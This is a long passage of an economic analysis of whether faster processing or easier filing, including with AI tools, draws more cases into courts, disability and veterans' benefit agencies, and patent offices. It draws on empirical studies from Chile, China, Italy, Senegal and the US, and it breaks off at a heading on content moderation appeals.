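When Jevons wrote *The Coal Question*, some people hoped that better engines would make Britain's coal last longer. One of his counterexamples was the Scottish iron industry. Between 1830 and 1863, ironmakers cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds, but their total coal use rose tenfold, so they must have been making more than 30 times as much iron. Railway building would have raised the demand for iron anyway, so better furnaces weren't the only cause of the increase.

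Whether efficiency lowers total use depends on how strongly people respond to the lower cost. Suppose a new boiler heats a house with 10 percent less gas. If the elasticity of demand for warmth with respect to its cost is −0.2, the household will use about 2 percent more heat and lose roughly a fifth of the saving. It would burn more gas than before only if the elasticity were more negative than −1.

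When greater efficiency makes heating or driving cheaper, people use more of it, which economists call direct rebound. In rich countries, they generally find that this offsets well under half of the energy saving, since people want only so much warmth and travel. Economy-wide rebound also includes the energy used to produce what households buy with the money they save, and the energy used by industries that grow because their costs have fallen. Estimates of it vary widely because they depend on models of the whole economy, and some suggest that it cancels much of the saving. Clear cases of backfire, in which greater efficiency raises total energy use, are uncommon. Backfire is most plausible for inventions like the steam engine, which was used in almost every industry.

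AI may be that kind of invention for the economy as a whole, but one office uses it for a limited set of tasks. Also, a family with an efficient boiler pays less for each hour of warmth, so it has a direct reason to use more, but when AI saves a patent examiner an hour, the applicant pays the same fee and does the same paperwork. Applicants benefit only if the office uses that hour to shorten the wait by deciding more cases. If the office cuts its staff instead, the wait stays the same and there is no rebound.

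AI used by filers fits the energy comparison better, because the person who saves the effort also decides whether to file again. A company that can draft a patent application in a tenth of the time may well draft more of them.

### Waiting for an operation

Public hospitals in countries such as Britain don't charge patients for surgery. A family doctor refers the patient to a specialist, and if the specialist decides an operation is needed, the patient joins a waiting list. As in a court, the wait limits demand to some extent, as a price would elsewhere. Hospital waiting lists are therefore the closest match to an office with a queue and little or no fee.

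Shorter waiting lists can attract patients in several ways. Family doctors may refer people with milder symptoms instead of telling them to wait and see. Patients who would have paid for private surgery may stay with the public hospital, much as drivers leave a parallel road for a wider one. Surgeons with free slots may also recommend more operations. Economists call this physician-induced demand, and it differs from the other effects because the supplier creates the demand. Law firms can create demand for lawsuits in this way, but courts can't.

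It is difficult to measure how demand responds to waiting times because a town with many sick people has both more referrals and longer waits. A simple comparison of towns could suggest that longer waits attract patients, and the same problem may explain why one of the Italian court studies linked longer trials with more cases. Like Duranton and Turner, health economists use instrumental variables to address this. They have generally found that demand for non-urgent surgery falls as waits get longer, but less than proportionally. As with the office in the previous section, extra capacity can cut the wait further when this response is weaker.

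The number of people who are ill limits referrals, just as the number with grievances or entitlements limits filings, and few patients have much experience of the queue they are joining. These similarities are a reason to expect a modest response at courts and benefits offices too. But delay may matter less to some claimants than to patients. Someone waiting for a new hip is in pain the whole time, while some benefits are backdated to cover the wait if the claim succeeds.

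A bigger difference is that patients need a doctor's referral to join the list, and a doctor who thinks surgery is pointless can refuse. Nobody has to approve a benefit claim before it is filed, and many people sue without a lawyer. The effort of filing is the main thing that deters people, and filer-side AI reduces it. Hospital evidence is therefore a better guide to the effects of faster processing than to the effects of easier filing.

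## Courts that gained judges, deadlines or online filing

Some of the best evidence on the effects of easier filing comes from Chile. Until 2016, people there had to file new civil lawsuits on paper at the courthouse. A new law then moved the process online. Litigants now file through a website, judges sign decisions electronically, and court managers assign work through a shared computer system. The law did not change anyone's legal rights, so a rise in filings afterwards is unlikely to reflect new reasons to sue.

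### Filing without the trip

Chen, Ramos-Maqueda and Silveira (2026), in *Digital State Capacity and Contract Enforcement*, studied more than five million civil cases filed in Chile between January 2015 and October 2019. Thirteen of the country's 17 court districts switched to online filing in July 2016, and the four largest, including Santiago, followed in December. The researchers compared each court's monthly figures before and after its switch, allowing for changes that affected the whole country. After the switch, the average court received 22 percent more cases a month and closed 25 percent more. Monthly filings across Chile had risen by 28 percent by October 2019, but that figure includes the effects of anything else that changed in those three years.

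Most of the extra cases used a Chilean procedure that lets a company file a claim for an uncollectable debt of up to about $2,000 and declare at the same time that it does not intend to pursue the claim. The court closes the case within days and treats it as if it had never been filed. The company usually files only to document that it cannot collect the money. Before 2016, the wait for a judgment can hardly have deterred companies that did not want one, but having to take the papers to court for thousands of small debts probably did. The number of other cases barely changed in the year after the switch, so the extra filings seem to have come from easier filing and not from faster courts.

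Shorter waits are usually a plausible cause of a rise in filings, but in Chile the new filings themselves lowered the median duration of a case, which fell by about 25 percent. Suppose a court has five cases, which take 5, 10, 100, 200 and 300 days, so the median is 100 days. If two debt filings arrive and take 5 days each, the median drops to 10, although no case has become faster. Among Chile's other cases, the median fell by only 12 to 13 percent, and even that gain is doubtful, because the duration of closed cases started to rise again after about six months. Comparing waits before and after a reform is informative only if the cases are of the same kind.

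The change in the backlog is less clear because Chen and colleagues do not count pending cases. Closures rose by a larger percentage than filings, but they may have started from a lower level. A court that used to receive and close 100 cases a month would now receive 122 and close 125, so its backlog would shrink. A court that used to close only 60 of the 100 would now close 75 out of 122, and its backlog would grow by 47 cases a month instead of 40. Only about three million of the five million cases had closed by the end of the period. Some of the rest were recent, but many courts may have been falling behind.

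Companies that filed more than 10,000 cases during the period increased their filings the most. Less profitable companies also became more likely to file, so the reform helped some small users as well as the largest ones.

The study's main weakness is that the two groups of districts switched from paper only five months apart, so from December 2016 there were no paper courts left for comparison. Filings per court also began to fall back after about six months, possibly because companies had old debts waiting to be documented and filed them all at once.

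### Three courts on the internet

China moved hearings online too, in three new courts that handle only internet-related disputes, such as those over online purchases, online loans and copyright. The Hangzhou court opened in August 2017, and the Beijing and Guangzhou courts opened in September 2018. Li compared the three cities with other Chinese cities from 2010 to 2020. After the courts opened, the number of internet-related cases in the three cities rose by about 1,695 more per half-year than in the other cities. Other statistical methods gave estimates of 1,078 to 1,506. Li also repeated the analysis 1,000 times with randomly chosen cities and dates, and almost none of these placebo tests produced as large an increase.

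The figures cover all the courts in a city, so cases that moved from an older court to the internet court do not count as new. But Li had to count judgments published online, because complete official statistics are not available. The number of published judgments can rise without any increase in filings, since a new court might work through old cases faster or publish a larger share of its decisions. Li suggests that Hangzhou's court, as the first of its kind, was under particular pressure to perform well, and such a court might also be keen to publish its decisions.

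Relying on three cities is also a problem. The government picked them because they were centers of the digital industry, where online disputes might have multiplied anyway. Li found no sign that they had been diverging from other cities before the courts opened, which eases that concern. But the estimated increase is about 1,030 cases per half-year for Hangzhou and 2,140 for the other two, so one unusual city could change the average a great deal. The 1,695 estimate suggests that online courts attracted or decided many more cases, but it is a less reliable measure of how many more.

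As in Chile, experienced filers responded most. Cases in which someone had a lawyer increased by about 1,085 per half-year, and cases without lawyers by about 580. Procedural rulings, for example on withdrawn cases or on whether the court had jurisdiction, increased more than rulings on the substance of a dispute. Procedural rulings presumably take less of a judge's time, so judges' workload may have grown less than the number of cases.

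Cases also took 13 to 14 percent less time than in similar cities, and the appeal rate fell. The evidence on quality is mixed. Li had a large language model score 9,526 judgments on a 100-point scale for their reasoning, clarity and handling of facts. Compared with other cities, scores rose by 1.6 points in Hangzhou but fell by 5.7 in Beijing and 3.0 in Guangzhou. A model that reads only the judgment cannot detect evidence that the judge overlooked, so these scores are a weak check on accuracy.

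### How much does the wait deter people?

In both countries, filing became cheaper at the same time as the courts changed how they worked. To isolate the effect of the wait, researchers have compared courts with long and short queues. Bielen and colleagues used data on 36 European countries for 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2012 to test Priest's idea of a congestion equilibrium, under which countries with larger backlogs should have fewer lawsuits, other things being equal.

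Bielen and colleagues compared countries after allowing for income, the number of cases each judge resolved and how independent business leaders considered the courts to be. Among countries with independent courts, 64 more pending cases per judge (the average was 102) went with 12 to 20 percent fewer lawsuits. The difference was about 36 percent in the most litigious of these countries, while there was no clear effect in less litigious ones. Without these adjustments, countries with more pending cases per judge have more lawsuits per person, as expected, since more lawsuits add to the backlog.

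Bielen and colleagues think that longer waits deter more people from suing in litigious countries because people there go to court over smaller disputes. Where people sue only over something important, a longer wait seldom deters them. They also suggest that plaintiffs put up with delay where judges are open to influence, because those who sue there can be confident of winning.

These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Backlogs changed little within each country over the six years, so the result rests mostly on comparing countries as different as Finland, with 18 lawsuits a year per 10,000 people, and Russia, with 955. Bielen and colleagues had no usable data on what it costs to sue or on alternatives such as mediation. They argue that if more lawsuits create larger backlogs, their estimates understate the deterrent effect. However, a government that expects many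 lawsuits may hire more judges, and the country would then have many lawsuits and few pending cases per judge even if the wait deterred nobody.

Italy allows a cleaner comparison because people have to use their local court. Peyrache and Zago first compared the country's 165 courts with one another and found that slower courts received more cases. But when they compared each court with itself over time, a 10 percent longer wait was followed by about 1.6 percent fewer filings the next year, an elasticity of −0.16. Their other estimates of this kind ranged from −0.12 to −0.38.

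The table shows what these elasticities would mean in the simple model of an office with a queue if the office could decide 20 percent more cases. The European figures are rough conversions at the average backlog. The last row is the older Italian estimate by Felli and colleagues, which covers 26 larger districts between 1991 and 2002.

| Where | Elasticity of filings with respect to the wait | Eventual fall in the wait |
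|---|---|---|
| Italy, 165 courts, preferred estimate | −0.16 | 68 percent |
| Italy, 165 courts, highest estimate | −0.38 | 38 percent |
| Europe, average for countries with independent courts | −0.2 to −0.3 | 46 to 60 percent |
| Europe, most litigious countries with independent courts | −0.6 | 26 percent |
| Italy, 26 districts | −0.75 | 22 percent |

Even with the strongest response in the table, people wait about a fifth less than before. The difference between 22 and 68 percent matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for more judges, but the studies do not settle it. Italy is among Europe's most litigious countries, so the results of Bielen and colleagues suggest a strong response there, unless people doubt that its courts are independent. Peyrache and Zago relate filings to the previous year's wait, so their estimate may be too low for the long run because it would miss people who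 take several years to notice that a court has become faster.

Chile provides a partial check on these elasticities. If the wait for its other cases fell by about 12 percent, the number of those cases should have risen by about 2 percent with an elasticity of −0.16, or about 10 percent with −0.75. The number barely changed in the first year, which fits −0.16 better.

Peyrache and Zago used −0.16 when they simulated the reforms that together would cut Italy's average delay to about 6 months. In their model, most of the gain comes from better management. They expect the average delay to settle at 13 months without the reforms. It would fall to 8.6 months if every court did as well as the best courts with similar numbers of judges and pending cases. Hiring 10 percent more judges would cut it to 10.4 months, and 25 percent more to 9.2. Extra judges help less than the table suggests because, in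 this model, courts also decide fewer cases as their queues shrink. All of these gains would be smaller if filers responded more strongly, and few organizations bring every branch up to the standard of their best.

### What judges do with spare time

All these calculations assume that more judges decide more cases. In *Courts in a Transition Economy* (2015), Dimitrova-Grajzl, Grajzl and colleagues examined 113 Bulgarian district courts from 2005 to 2013 and found that this was often untrue. In the 27 large courts, additional judges made no measurable difference to the number of cases decided. In the 86 small ones, 10 percent more judges led to only about 2 percent more decisions. Caseload mattered much more. When a court had 10 percent more pending and new cases combined, its judges decided about 10 percent more.

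The researchers suggest that judges work harder when the backlog grows and ease off when new colleagues arrive. If so, a court can absorb part of a surge in filings without hiring, but may also gain little from hiring. Judges did not seem to become careless when they sped up, since parties did not appeal significantly more often in years when a court decided more cases than expected for its size and caseload. Appeals are an imperfect measure of the quality of decisions, because people also appeal for other reasons.

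Part of the result has a simpler explanation. A court that keeps up with its cases cannot decide many more until more people file, because a new judge has few old cases to work on. Bulgarian courts reported an average of 70 days for non-criminal cases in 2012, less than half the median in a European comparison. This would not explain the large courts as well, however, if their judges were as overloaded as Dimitrova-Grajzl and colleagues believe.

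The study provides little evidence about induced demand. It held a court's caseload constant when estimating the effect of extra judges, which leaves out any cases that the new judges attracted. It also had no outside event that changed the number of judges, and it relied on each court's past figures to separate cause from effect.

In 2012, Israel appointed six senior registrars, officials who can decide some cases, to hold evening hearings in two of the country's six magistrates' court districts. It chose these districts because of where the court buildings stood, not because of their workload. Each civil judge there then had about 14 percent fewer cases. *Manna from Heaven for Judges* (Engel and Weinshall, 2020) compared a random sample of 2,085 small claims from all six districts before and after the change.

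The judges with fewer cases were more likely to hear witnesses and decide on the merits, and they wrote more detailed opinions. Plaintiffs were at least 18 percent more likely to win everything they asked for. An earlier Israeli study had also found that courts did not decide more cases when they gained judges, and attributed this to judges choosing leisure. Engel and Weinshall's results suggest that at least some of the time saved goes into better decisions. So if an office uses AI to save staff time and the number of decisions stays the same, the tools have not necessarily failed.

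Engel and Weinshall found no sign that cases moved to the districts with more staff. They chose small claims partly because claimants seldom have a lawyer and usually sue only once, so they are unlikely to know which district is less busy. We can therefore infer little from this result about debt collectors or law firms.

More careful decisions could still attract filings later, if they make claimants more likely to win. For a claimant with a 50 percent chance of winning $10,000, cutting the wait from 20 months to 10 makes the claim worth only about $200 more today, at a discount rate of 5 percent a year. If more careful judges raised the chance of winning by 18 percent, to 59 percent, the claim would be worth about $900 more before discounting. But defendants might notice the change too, and pay before anyone files.

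### Deadlines in Dakar

A court can also speed up cases without hiring anyone. In 2013, Senegal gave judges in civil and commercial cases four months to complete the pre-trial stage, in which the parties submit their evidence and arguments. It also let judges reject a poorly documented case at the first hearing. In *The Speed of Justice*, Kondylis and Stein (2021) followed 5,297 cases at the main court in Dakar, where six chambers (groups of judges) adopted the rules at different times between November 2013 and March 2014.

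The reform shortened the pre-trial stage, which had averaged 157 days, by 46 days. The share of cases that finished this stage within four months rose from 49 to about 73 percent. Judges held fewer hearings and set firmer deadlines. The decision stage that followed did not take longer, and the parties were no more likely to say they would appeal.

Filings may have risen, but the evidence is weak. Kondylis and Stein estimate that each chamber's new cases per hearing date rose by about 7, from 14, with a margin of error from 2 fewer to 16 more. They see no sudden change in the monthly pattern and conclude that the reform did not affect the number of incoming cases. However, a stricter statistical test, designed for a small number of chambers, suggests that the increase was not due to chance.

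Even if the increase was real, the new rules might not have caused it. One chamber closed shortly before the reform began, and another closed soon after the last chamber had adopted it. If the court had spread the same number of cases evenly over five chambers instead of seven, each would have received 40 percent more. The court's president assigned cases to chambers and claimants could not choose, so comparing chambers cannot show whether a faster court attracted more people to Dakar's courts as a whole. The number of open cases per judge stayed roughly flat, so any extra filings did not overload the judges.

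Early rejection might have discouraged people with weak cases while the shorter wait encouraged others. Under the new rules, judges rejected about 17 percent of cases at the first hearing, which had been practically impossible before. Of the 54 rejected cases between companies that Kondylis and Stein could trace, about a third returned to the court, after two months on average. In several of the returning cases the plaintiff dropped the claim, so rejection may have spared the judges some work even when the case came back.

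Companies valued the speed. Their monthly revenue was 3 to 5 percent lower for every 100 days a case spent in the pre-trial stage, and in a survey they said they would pay 50 percent more in legal costs for the faster procedure. They might therefore bring more cases once they trust the court to stay fast. The study covers new cases only until February 2015, less than a year after the last chamber adopted the rules, which may have been too soon to see an increase.

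### Why the results differ

Extra judges can increase filings only if the court decides more cases, the wait falls, people find out, and enough of them care. Large Bulgarian courts did not decide more cases when they gained judges. Small claimants in Israel may never have heard about the new registrars, and filers in Italy seem to have cared only a little. A weak response at any of these steps is enough to keep the total effect small. Office-side AI can increase filings only through the same steps, although it may raise the number of decisions more reliably than a few new judges would.

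Deadlines can shorten cases without requiring more decisions. But if a court has no spare time, hurrying one stage may only move the queue to the next. That did not happen in Dakar, where judges cut hearings they seem not to have needed. The reform also made it harder to bring a badly prepared case, so it could have either raised or lowered filings.

A lower filing cost can raise filings without any of these steps. Suppose documenting a bad debt is worth $30 to a Chilean company, and filing the claim costs $40 on paper and $5 online. The company would file nothing on paper, but it gains $25 per claim online, and if it has 10,000 bad debts, it may file them all. For someone with a $10,000 dispute and $3,000 in costs, the same $35 saving only lowers the chance of winning needed to make a lawsuit worthwhile from 30 percent to 29.65 percent. This would explain why debt filings in Chile jumped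 while other cases barely moved.

Chile's reform spared people the trip to the courthouse, but they still had to write the claim or pay a lawyer to do it. AI that helps filers can also reduce that work or expense. A chatbot that saved the claimant $2,000 would lower the 30 percent to 10 percent. Contested cases, which a judge cannot close in a few days, could therefore rise far more than they did in Chile.

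## Benefit claims and patent applications when filing or deciding got easier

Most of Chile's extra cases came from companies documenting bad debts, so they are weak evidence on whether easier filing helps people with a good claim. Disability benefits provide better evidence because researchers can count both the people who apply and the people who qualify. Applicants have no opponent who might settle, and the agency judges them all by the same medical rules.

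### Who gives up on a disability claim

Scholars of public administration use the term "administrative burden" for the effort of learning about a program and complying with its rules, and for the psychological strain of dealing with an agency. For a disability claim, this burden includes collecting years of medical and job records and describing to strangers what one can no longer do. Making any of this easier tends to raise demand. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting city services, which increased requests by 33 percent.

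In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that a tedious application can steer benefits to the right people, because those who could be earning good money give up the most income by applying. But it can also screen out people who need the benefits, since a form that a healthy accountant finishes in an evening may defeat someone with depression or little schooling.

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out*, tested this with closures of Social Security field offices in the United States. Staff at these offices help people apply for disability benefits but do not make the medical decisions, according to a summary of the study by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. When an office closes, applying gets harder for people nearby, but the medical rules stay the same.

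Around closed offices, applications fell by 10 percent, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 percent. If 100 people used to apply and 40 qualified, then after the closure 90 apply and about 34 qualify. If the closure didn't change the outcomes of those 90, about 6 of the 10 people who stopped applying would have qualified, compared with 40 percent of all applicants before. Some of the 90 may also have lost claims they would have won with help. Either way, the extra hassle was bad at separating valid claims from invalid ones. It most affected people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

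Deshpande and Li attribute the drop in claims partly to crowding at neighboring offices. If they are right, the closures produced induced demand in reverse, since less capacity led to longer lines and so to fewer claims.

Making applications easier had a smaller effect. In 2009 the Social Security Administration introduced iClaim, a simpler online application for Social Security Disability Insurance, which supports workers who can no longer hold a job. In *The Effect of Lower Transaction Costs on Social Security Disability Insurance*, Foote, Grosz and Rennane (2019) compared counties where high-speed internet was common with counties where it was rare. They estimate that applications rose by 1.6 percent in counties with internet access one standard deviation above the mean, better than in roughly five out of six counties.

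This comparison between counties leaves out any effect iClaim had equally in all of them. The system also arrived during a deep recession, when many people who had lost their jobs were applying, and the recession may have affected well-connected counties differently. Still, 1.6 percent is far below the 22 percent rise in Chile's courts. An online form saves a trip or a phone call, but applicants still have to gather medical records and cope with months of uncertainty.

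In an earlier version of the paper, Foote and colleagues estimated that applications rose by 1.8 percent and appeals by 3.3 percent. People appeal after an unfavorable decision, so some of the new applicants may have had weaker cases, or more of those who lost may have appealed. Whatever the reason, staff handling appeals faced a larger percentage increase than staff handling new claims.

A 2015 study by David Autor and colleagues, cited by Deshpande and Li, found that the application process itself lowers the later earnings of people whose claims fail. Applicants have to show that they cannot do much work, so many stay out of a job while they wait for an answer. Office-side AI that speeds up decisions would shorten that wait, which is a benefit even if it also attracts more claims.

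### Veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays monthly compensation to people whose military service injured them or made them ill. In fiscal year 2025 it paid over $195 billion to 6.9 million veterans and relatives, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO). VA has automated part of the work of deciding compensation claims.

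The War Horse (2026), a news site that covers the military, describes the main tool, Automated Decision Support, which searches a veteran's file and other federal records for relevant evidence and summarizes it for a claims processor. The processor still decides how disabled the veteran is. Automating this step is sensible because gathering and digesting evidence used to cause most of the wait. VA first used the tool for conditions covered by the PACT Act of 2022 and has since extended it to more than 170 diagnostic codes.

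The PACT Act also required VA to presume that military service had caused certain illnesses in veterans exposed to toxic substances, so these veterans no longer had to prove the link. VA has since received more than 3.5 million claims related to the act, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Modernization Effort Dramatically Cuts Benefits Claims Backlog*.

The table compares claims received with claims decided. VA uses "backlog" only for claims pending more than 125 days, so they are labeled "overdue" in the last column. The 2022 figures and the 2024 and 2025 figures for claims received are estimates based on growth rates VA announced.

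| Fiscal year | Claims received | Claims decided | Overdue claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 1.75 million | about 1.7 million | over 175,000 during 2022 |
| 2023 | 2.43 million | nearly 2 million | about 400,000 in January 2024 |
| 2024 | about 2.5 million | 2.52 million | about 265,000 in January 2025 |
| 2025 | about 2.75 million | over 3 million | about 100,000 in January 2026 |

In fiscal 2023 claims rose by 39 percent, and VA received about 450,000 more claims than it decided. Overdue claims more than doubled, so veterans cannot have been responding to faster decisions. VA (2024) attributes the increase to the largest outreach campaign in its history. Gallucci, a Veterans of Foreign Wars official, adds in the statement *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes* that the queue had already begun to grow during the pandemic, when VA paused medical examinations.

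An earlier rule change had a similar effect. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2025), another GAO testimony, reports that in 2010 VA began to presume that Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, had caused several more diseases, and then had to decide 260,000 new and previously denied claims.

#### Did the shorter wait attract claims?

The average time to decide a claim fell from 152 days in fiscal 2024 to 121 in 2025 and 81 in early 2026, according to Gallucci. Claims rose at the same time, but the timing does not fit well with veterans filing more because decisions were faster. By late February 2025, VA had received 15.6 percent more claims than a year earlier (VA 2025), although the wait had only just begun to fall. By August the increase was down to 10 percent, as American Legion's *VA processes more claims in a single year than ever before* (2025) reported, and VA was deciding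 claims 17.8 percent faster. If speed had been the main attraction, the increase should have grown as the wait fell, unless veterans were slow to notice.

In 2026 VA reduced its overdue claims, but the total number pending hardly changed, so new claims seem to have arrived about as fast as staff decided them. DAV, a group for disabled veterans, counted almost 575,000 pending claims in January, about 100,000 of them overdue. Later in the year, fewer than 70,000 were overdue, or 11.6 percent of all pending claims, according to Air Force Times' *VA claims backlog drops below 70,000 for first time in six years* (2026). That implies about 590,000 pending claims, slightly more than in January.

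VA decided two million claims in the first eight months of the fiscal year, a rate of three million a year. If the total queue stayed the same size, VA must have received claims at about the same rate, some 20 percent more than in 2024. This looks like the case in the simple queue model where all the slots are full and filings rise until they match what the office can decide.

The shorter wait's share of that 20 percent increase is uncertain, but the court estimates allow a rough check. The wait fell by almost half between 2024 and 2026. With the strongest of the Italian estimates, an elasticity of −0.75, that would have raised claims by about 60 percent. With the weakest, −0.16, the increase would have been about 11 percent. The actual increase is closer to the lower figure, and other causes explain part of it. DAV describes a spread of "claims sharks" since the PACT Act, unaccredited agents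 who illegally charge veterans for help with claims and so have an incentive to encourage more of them. Veterans may also respond more strongly once they have had time to hear that VA is faster.

Some veterans now use AI as well. The War Horse interviewed an 80-year-old Vietnam veteran who asked ChatGPT to write the narrative for a supplemental claim. Six weeks later, VA raised his monthly payment by $2,000. His case shows how hard the causes are to separate, since he used AI to file with an agency that was using AI to decide. It also shows that extra claims can be valid, and VA granted over 60 percent of the first million claims it decided in fiscal 2025.

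It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the speed. VA hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and in 2025 it required up to 25 hours of overtime a month. DAV credits the new staff for the smaller backlog. A former claims rater told The War Horse that Automated Decision Support helped him process more claims but was "really hit or miss", because he often had to find evidence it had overlooked. Government Executive (2026) found 28 AI projects related to benefits processing in VA's inventory, most of them not yet in use.

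No published study seems to isolate the effect of VA's AI on the number of claims, but one would be possible because VA introduced the tool for some diagnostic codes before others. A researcher could compare how many claims veterans made for each condition before and after VA began using the tool for it. The earliest conditions would be of little use, because the PACT Act changed the rules for them at about the same time.

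#### Errors and second attempts

Faster decisions can create more work if people have to return to get mistakes corrected. VA checks a sample of its decisions, and Cohen (2026), a congressman's letter to VA, reports that only 81.73 percent of claims were fully correct in the three months to February 2026. The War Horse later put the figure at about 84 percent. If that rate held for three million claims, about 480,000 would contain at least one mistake, though some mistakes don't affect the payment.

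VA's accuracy was falling before the push for speed in 2025. It decided about 97 percent of individual medical issues correctly in early 2022 and about 90 percent by the end of 2024, when thousands of new employees were still learning the job. By the spring of 2026 the rate had recovered to about 94 percent. These rates are higher than the rate for whole claims because a claim can cover many conditions, and one error makes the whole claim count as wrong.

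VA says that the share of decisions that veterans appeal has stayed at about 11 percent. At that rate, two million decisions produce 220,000 appeals and three million produce 330,000. Not all of these reach the Board of Veterans' Appeals, because veterans can also ask a senior claims processor for a new review. But the board decided only about 125,000 appeals in fiscal 2025, and VA has since raised the quota for the most experienced lawyers who draft its decisions from three a week to four. Curda told The War Horse that appeals have tended to rise when the claims backlog falls. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports that wrong denials and long appeals have left some veterans without benefits.

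VA's software has performed poorly where it has gone beyond summarizing evidence. According to Thomas, VA's inspector general reviewed automated decisions on benefits for the families of veterans who died because of their service. It found legal or procedural problems in almost all the decisions and letters, especially in the legally required notices. A family that gets a faulty notice may still have received the right amount, but may be unsure why VA decided as it did and how to appeal.

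### How a busy patent office can attract weak applications

When a benefits office makes mistakes, some of the same people come back. Mistakes at a patent office can also attract people who would not otherwise have applied, because a patent on a weak invention may be worth a lot of money.

*Patent Office in Innovation Policy* (Caillaud and Duchêne, 2007) models an overloaded patent office, where hurried examiners let weak applications through and so attract more of them. Depending on the fee and how strictly the office tests whether an invention is obvious, firms in the model can end up either investing heavily in research and applying only when they have something worth patenting, or doing little research, filing opportunistically and receiving bad patents.

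An example shows why both states can last with the same fees, staff and inventions. Suppose examiners have 20,000 hours a year, and firms have 1,000 strong inventions and 1,000 weak ones. A patent is worth $50,000, and applying costs $12,000 in fees and attorney's bills. If firms file only the strong inventions, each application gets 20 hours, and a weak one would have a 10 percent chance of being granted. Its expected payoff would be $5,000, less than the cost of applying, so firms don't file weak inventions. If firms file everything, each application gets 10 hours, and a weak one has, say, a 40 percent chance. Its expected payoff is then $20,000, so firms keep filing them.

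An office stuck in the second state could escape by raising the fee by more than $8,000. The weak applications would stop, each examiner would have more time, and the office could later lower the fee without bringing them back. In the meantime, firms with strong inventions would also pay the higher fee. Caillaud and Duchêne find that both states are often possible under the same policy, which makes it hard to predict the effect of a change in fees or standards.

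AI used by examiners has a different effect here than in the queue models. If AI let examiners do a full 20-hour review in 10 hours, they could fully review all 2,000 applications. The chance of a weak application being granted would fall to 10 percent, and firms would stop filing weak ones. The office would then receive half as many applications, provided that the AI-assisted review was as accurate as the old one and that applicants could tell.

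AI that helps filers has the opposite effect. If drafting software cut the cost of applying from $12,000 to $4,000, a weak application would be worth filing even when examiners are careful, because its expected payoff is $5,000. The well-behaved state would no longer exist, and only a higher fee or more accurate examination could restore it.

Eckert and Langinier's (2013) survey describes how economists worried about growing numbers of applications and the quality of patents long before generative AI. The American system may be more robust than the overload model predicts. Matcham, in *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination*, modeled the negotiation between applicant and examiner and concluded that US examiners screen fairly well, largely because they are well motivated. That may no longer be true, since the USPTO has recently demanded more output from examiners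 and given them less training.

### What patent applicants respond to

Economists who compare fees and filings at the large patent offices generally find that a 10 percent higher fee reduces applications by roughly 3 to 5 percent. The fee is a small part of what an applicant pays, however. If the official fees are about $2,000 and the attorney costs $10,000, a 10 percent higher fee adds $200, or less than 2 percent of the total. Applicants who react that much to $200 might react strongly to software that saves them several thousand dollars. A fee elasticity of −0.3 would imply an elasticity of about −1.8 for the total cost, so a 10 percent saving on the total would bring in close to 20 percent more applications.

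This extrapolation is fragile because companies may pay more attention to an official price change than to a gradual fall in their legal bills, and few have a large stock of unpatented inventions ready to file. So far the counts show no such jump. Squires (2026), the testimony of the USPTO's director, reports 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, an increase of 2 percent (a narrower count than GAO's 527,000 for the year before). Either drafting software has not yet cut the cost by much, or applicants respond less than the fee estimates imply.

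There seems to be no published estimate of how waiting times affect the number of patent applications. Between the end of 2020 and January 2025, the average wait for a first decision grew from 14.8 to 20.5 months, according to the USPTO's annual report for 2025. USPTO slides (2025) show that applications still rose by about 3.7 percent between 2021 and 2024. This suggests that the wait does not deter many applicants, though other factors may have pushed filings up.

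Long waits for a decision may do little to discourage patent applications. Rights to an invention depend on the filing date, so a company that delays applying risks losing them to a competitor. Once it has applied, it keeps that date while it works out whether the product will sell, and a slow decision postpones part of the attorney's bill. A start-up that needs a patent to attract investors will care more about speed.

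The same slides show that a small increase in demand can build a long queue. Filings rose by 3.7 percent, but the number of unexamined applications rose by 21.7 percent because examiners fell a little further behind every year.

### AI at the patent office

The USPTO has since brought the number down, though less quickly than it planned.

| | Unexamined applications |
|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 576,103 |
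| January 2025 | 837,928 |
| September 2025 | 788,229 |
| April 2026 | 776,995 |
| August 2026 | about 756,000 |
| Goal for September 2026 | about 688,000 |

The agency met about a third of its goal for fiscal 2026 in the first eleven months. However, Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Celebrates Progress on Backlog of Applications* (2026) reports that examiners issued more first decisions than the office received new applications, for the first time in nearly a decade. About 1.26 million applications were pending at all stages in April 2026 (FedScoop, 2026), so nearly half a million were still pending after a first decision.

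The USPTO's AI tools mostly help search for earlier inventions, known as prior art. Nixon Peabody (2026), a law firm's note, describes a search assistant that Squires said provides a top ten list of prior art before the first decision. In a pilot called ASAP!, the office sends applicants the results of an automated search before an examiner takes up the case. An applicant who sees a close match can narrow the claims or give up, which saves the examiner time. Tools like this could reduce the work each filing causes, while tools that only speed up examiners leave weak applications in the queue.

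The pilot is too small to have affected the queue much. The USPTO (2026) said it would accept applications until June 2026 or until each of its technology divisions had at least 400. That is around 3,200 applications across the eight divisions, less than 1 percent of a year's filings. In March, the office waived the fee for joining, which may mean that applicants were slow to volunteer.

Most of the improvement probably has causes other than AI. The annual report credits the early progress in 2025 to measures such as moving examiners off other assignments and cutting their hours on non-examination work, both of which increase output without new software. No published study isolates the effect of the USPTO's AI on how many applications it receives. Such a study would have little to measure so far, because filings have grown slowly and the wait has only recently begun to shorten.

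AI-drafted applications are also hard to identify because the official counts do not separate them from the rest. Growth of 2 percent a year is modest. However, a patent attorney who drafts faster may use the time saved to write a longer application with more claims, which would add to examiners' work without changing the number of applications.

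## Content moderation appeals: what platform reports show

Patent offices and benefits agencies decide a case after someone asks them to, but social media companies mostly act before anyone asks. Their software scans posts, videos and accounts for breaches of company rules, and a user may not know there was a case until a video has been removed. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million records of such decisions, which the eight largest platforms in the European Union filed in the second half of 2025.

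### From detection to an outside ruling

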